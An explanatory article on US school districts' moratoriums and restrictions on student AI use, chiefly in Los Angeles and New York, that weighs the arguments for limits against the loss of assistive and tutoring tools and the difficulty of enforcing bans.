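Until September, Los Angeles students aged 13 or older could use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons on digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules. In June, the school board had voted to limit screen time. It set no limits on AI but created a committee to study it. District leaders announced the moratorium at the committee's first meeting. The announcement surprised some school officials, and parents who had come to demand a moratorium changed their speeches to thank the district.

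The restriction applies to district laptops and tablets. It is broader than New York's because it includes high school students, and K-12 Dive's account mentions no pilots. Federal law still requires the district to provide any technology written into a student's special education plan.

The rule is hard to apply to search engines. Google displays its AI summary automatically, so Los Angeles told students not to interact with it. Students can follow that instruction and still read the summary at the top of the page.

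LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reported mixed reactions from education experts and students in October. By early December, there was no public sign that the district had changed the restriction.

Other districts may follow. *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that about half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election had pledged to support a three-year moratorium. Some smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had already blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT. The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles cover nearly a million children, but they will barely change the results of district surveys because the two cities count as only two districts.

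### Arguments for limits

Parents' groups in both cities argue that schools shouldn't use AI with children until somebody has shown that it is safe and helps them learn. They are right that the evidence is thin, especially for American schools. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, told Klein that generative AI uses a lot of data, which is another reason for caution. Carroll is concerned about children's development. He had dyslexia as a child and values technology for students with disabilities, but he wants other children to learn to read, write and do math before they use tools that can do it for them.

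The American Federation of Teachers asked for less than New York later did. On May 27, 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, called for no student-facing AI through second grade and no companion chatbots before age 16, Legis1 reported. The union still runs its AI academy for teachers, so its concern is young children's use of AI rather than all AI in schools. Some members want stricter limits, and the coalition that campaigned in New York, which includes teachers from the city's union, asked for a two-year moratorium in every grade. One of the coalition's teachers argued that teenagers are especially vulnerable to chatbots.

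No study shows that second grade or eighth grade is the right cutoff. A rule against all student-facing AI in the earliest grades would exclude the Duval County reading tutor, which helped second-graders most. New York's rule might allow it, because the rule covers only generative AI, and a program that listens to a child read doesn't necessarily generate anything. Keeping chatbots away from six-year-olds would still be reasonable, because they can barely read the answers and can't judge them.

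### What a ban removes

Mote opposed categorical bans for much the same reason she opposed uniform rules. She thought students could lose useful tools, especially assistive ones. The recent restrictions partly address this concern. New York and Utah both exempt technology in a student's disability plan, and New York says other necessary tools will remain available to students with disabilities and English learners. A New York student with undiagnosed dyslexia could still go without a tool if her school doesn't recognize that she needs it.

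Her objection is stronger for ordinary students. A seventh-grade math class in New York can't use an AI tutor even if the teacher chooses the problems and supervises every minute, though seventh- and eighth-graders in Sierra Leone gained from roughly similar lessons. Britten adds that students still need to learn to use AI well, and calls prohibition "a holding pattern". Britten heads an organization that works on AI in education and would presumably prefer more AI in schools, but the point about planning is fair, because a district that bans AI without planning a next step makes no progress.

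Supporters of a pause answer that it allows time to develop safer products. Jones hopes the moratoriums will produce some ideas for building safe school products, which she says are "not even close" now. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, thinks restrictions also push companies to remove the worst features because they want to sell to large districts. That seems plausible for products made for schools, but the maker of a public chatbot has less to lose from a school ban because students can still use it at home.

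Waiting won't by itself produce evidence, however. New York's pilots involve only high school students, so they can't show whether AI helps or harms the younger children covered by the moratorium. Schools also volunteer for the pilots, and those that apply may already have unusually keen teachers, which could skew the results. Los Angeles has stopped all student use, so it has none to study in its own classrooms.

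If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could still learn a good deal by choosing among them by lottery and comparing students' results on a test taken without AI. But fifteen minutes a week may be too little to produce a measurable effect, and the advisory report is due in April, before the school year ends. Comparing test scores from before and after the moratorium would be even less informative, because the new screen limits began at the same time.

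Justin Reich, the MIT researcher, told Kiowa County Press that writing a guide to AI in 2026 is like writing one to aviation in 1905. He said people are largely making up policies as they go, including moratoriums, and advised them to admit this and expect to revise the rules. By that standard, a one-year limit with a public review is better than a permanent ban, and Utah's two-year reviews are better than Ohio's single deadline.

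### Phones and homework

Noelle Ellerson Ng of the School Superintendents Association gave Kiowa County Press the most common objection to bans. A school can block AI on its own devices and network, she said, but "you're only one personal device away" from having it in the building. Personal devices should be less of a problem in New York than in most districts, because the state has also banned students' use of cellphones at school. If schools enforce both rules, a sixth-grader should have few chances to use a chatbot in class.

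Neither rule applies at home, where students can most easily have a chatbot do their homework. The ALEKS study found its warning signs when students were unsupervised. A classroom ban can't prevent unsupervised use at home, and it may remove supervised uses while leaving the riskier ones in place. Some children have a parent who can show them how to question a chatbot's answer, but others will have nobody to teach them this until high school.

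Clancy calls it "a lazy argument" to say that because AI is everywhere, schools shouldn't try to ban it. She has a point, since schools also forbid many things that children can do at home. But a district that wants students to do their own thinking would have to change homework as well as software. It could have students write graded essays in class and use homework for reading and ungraded practice.
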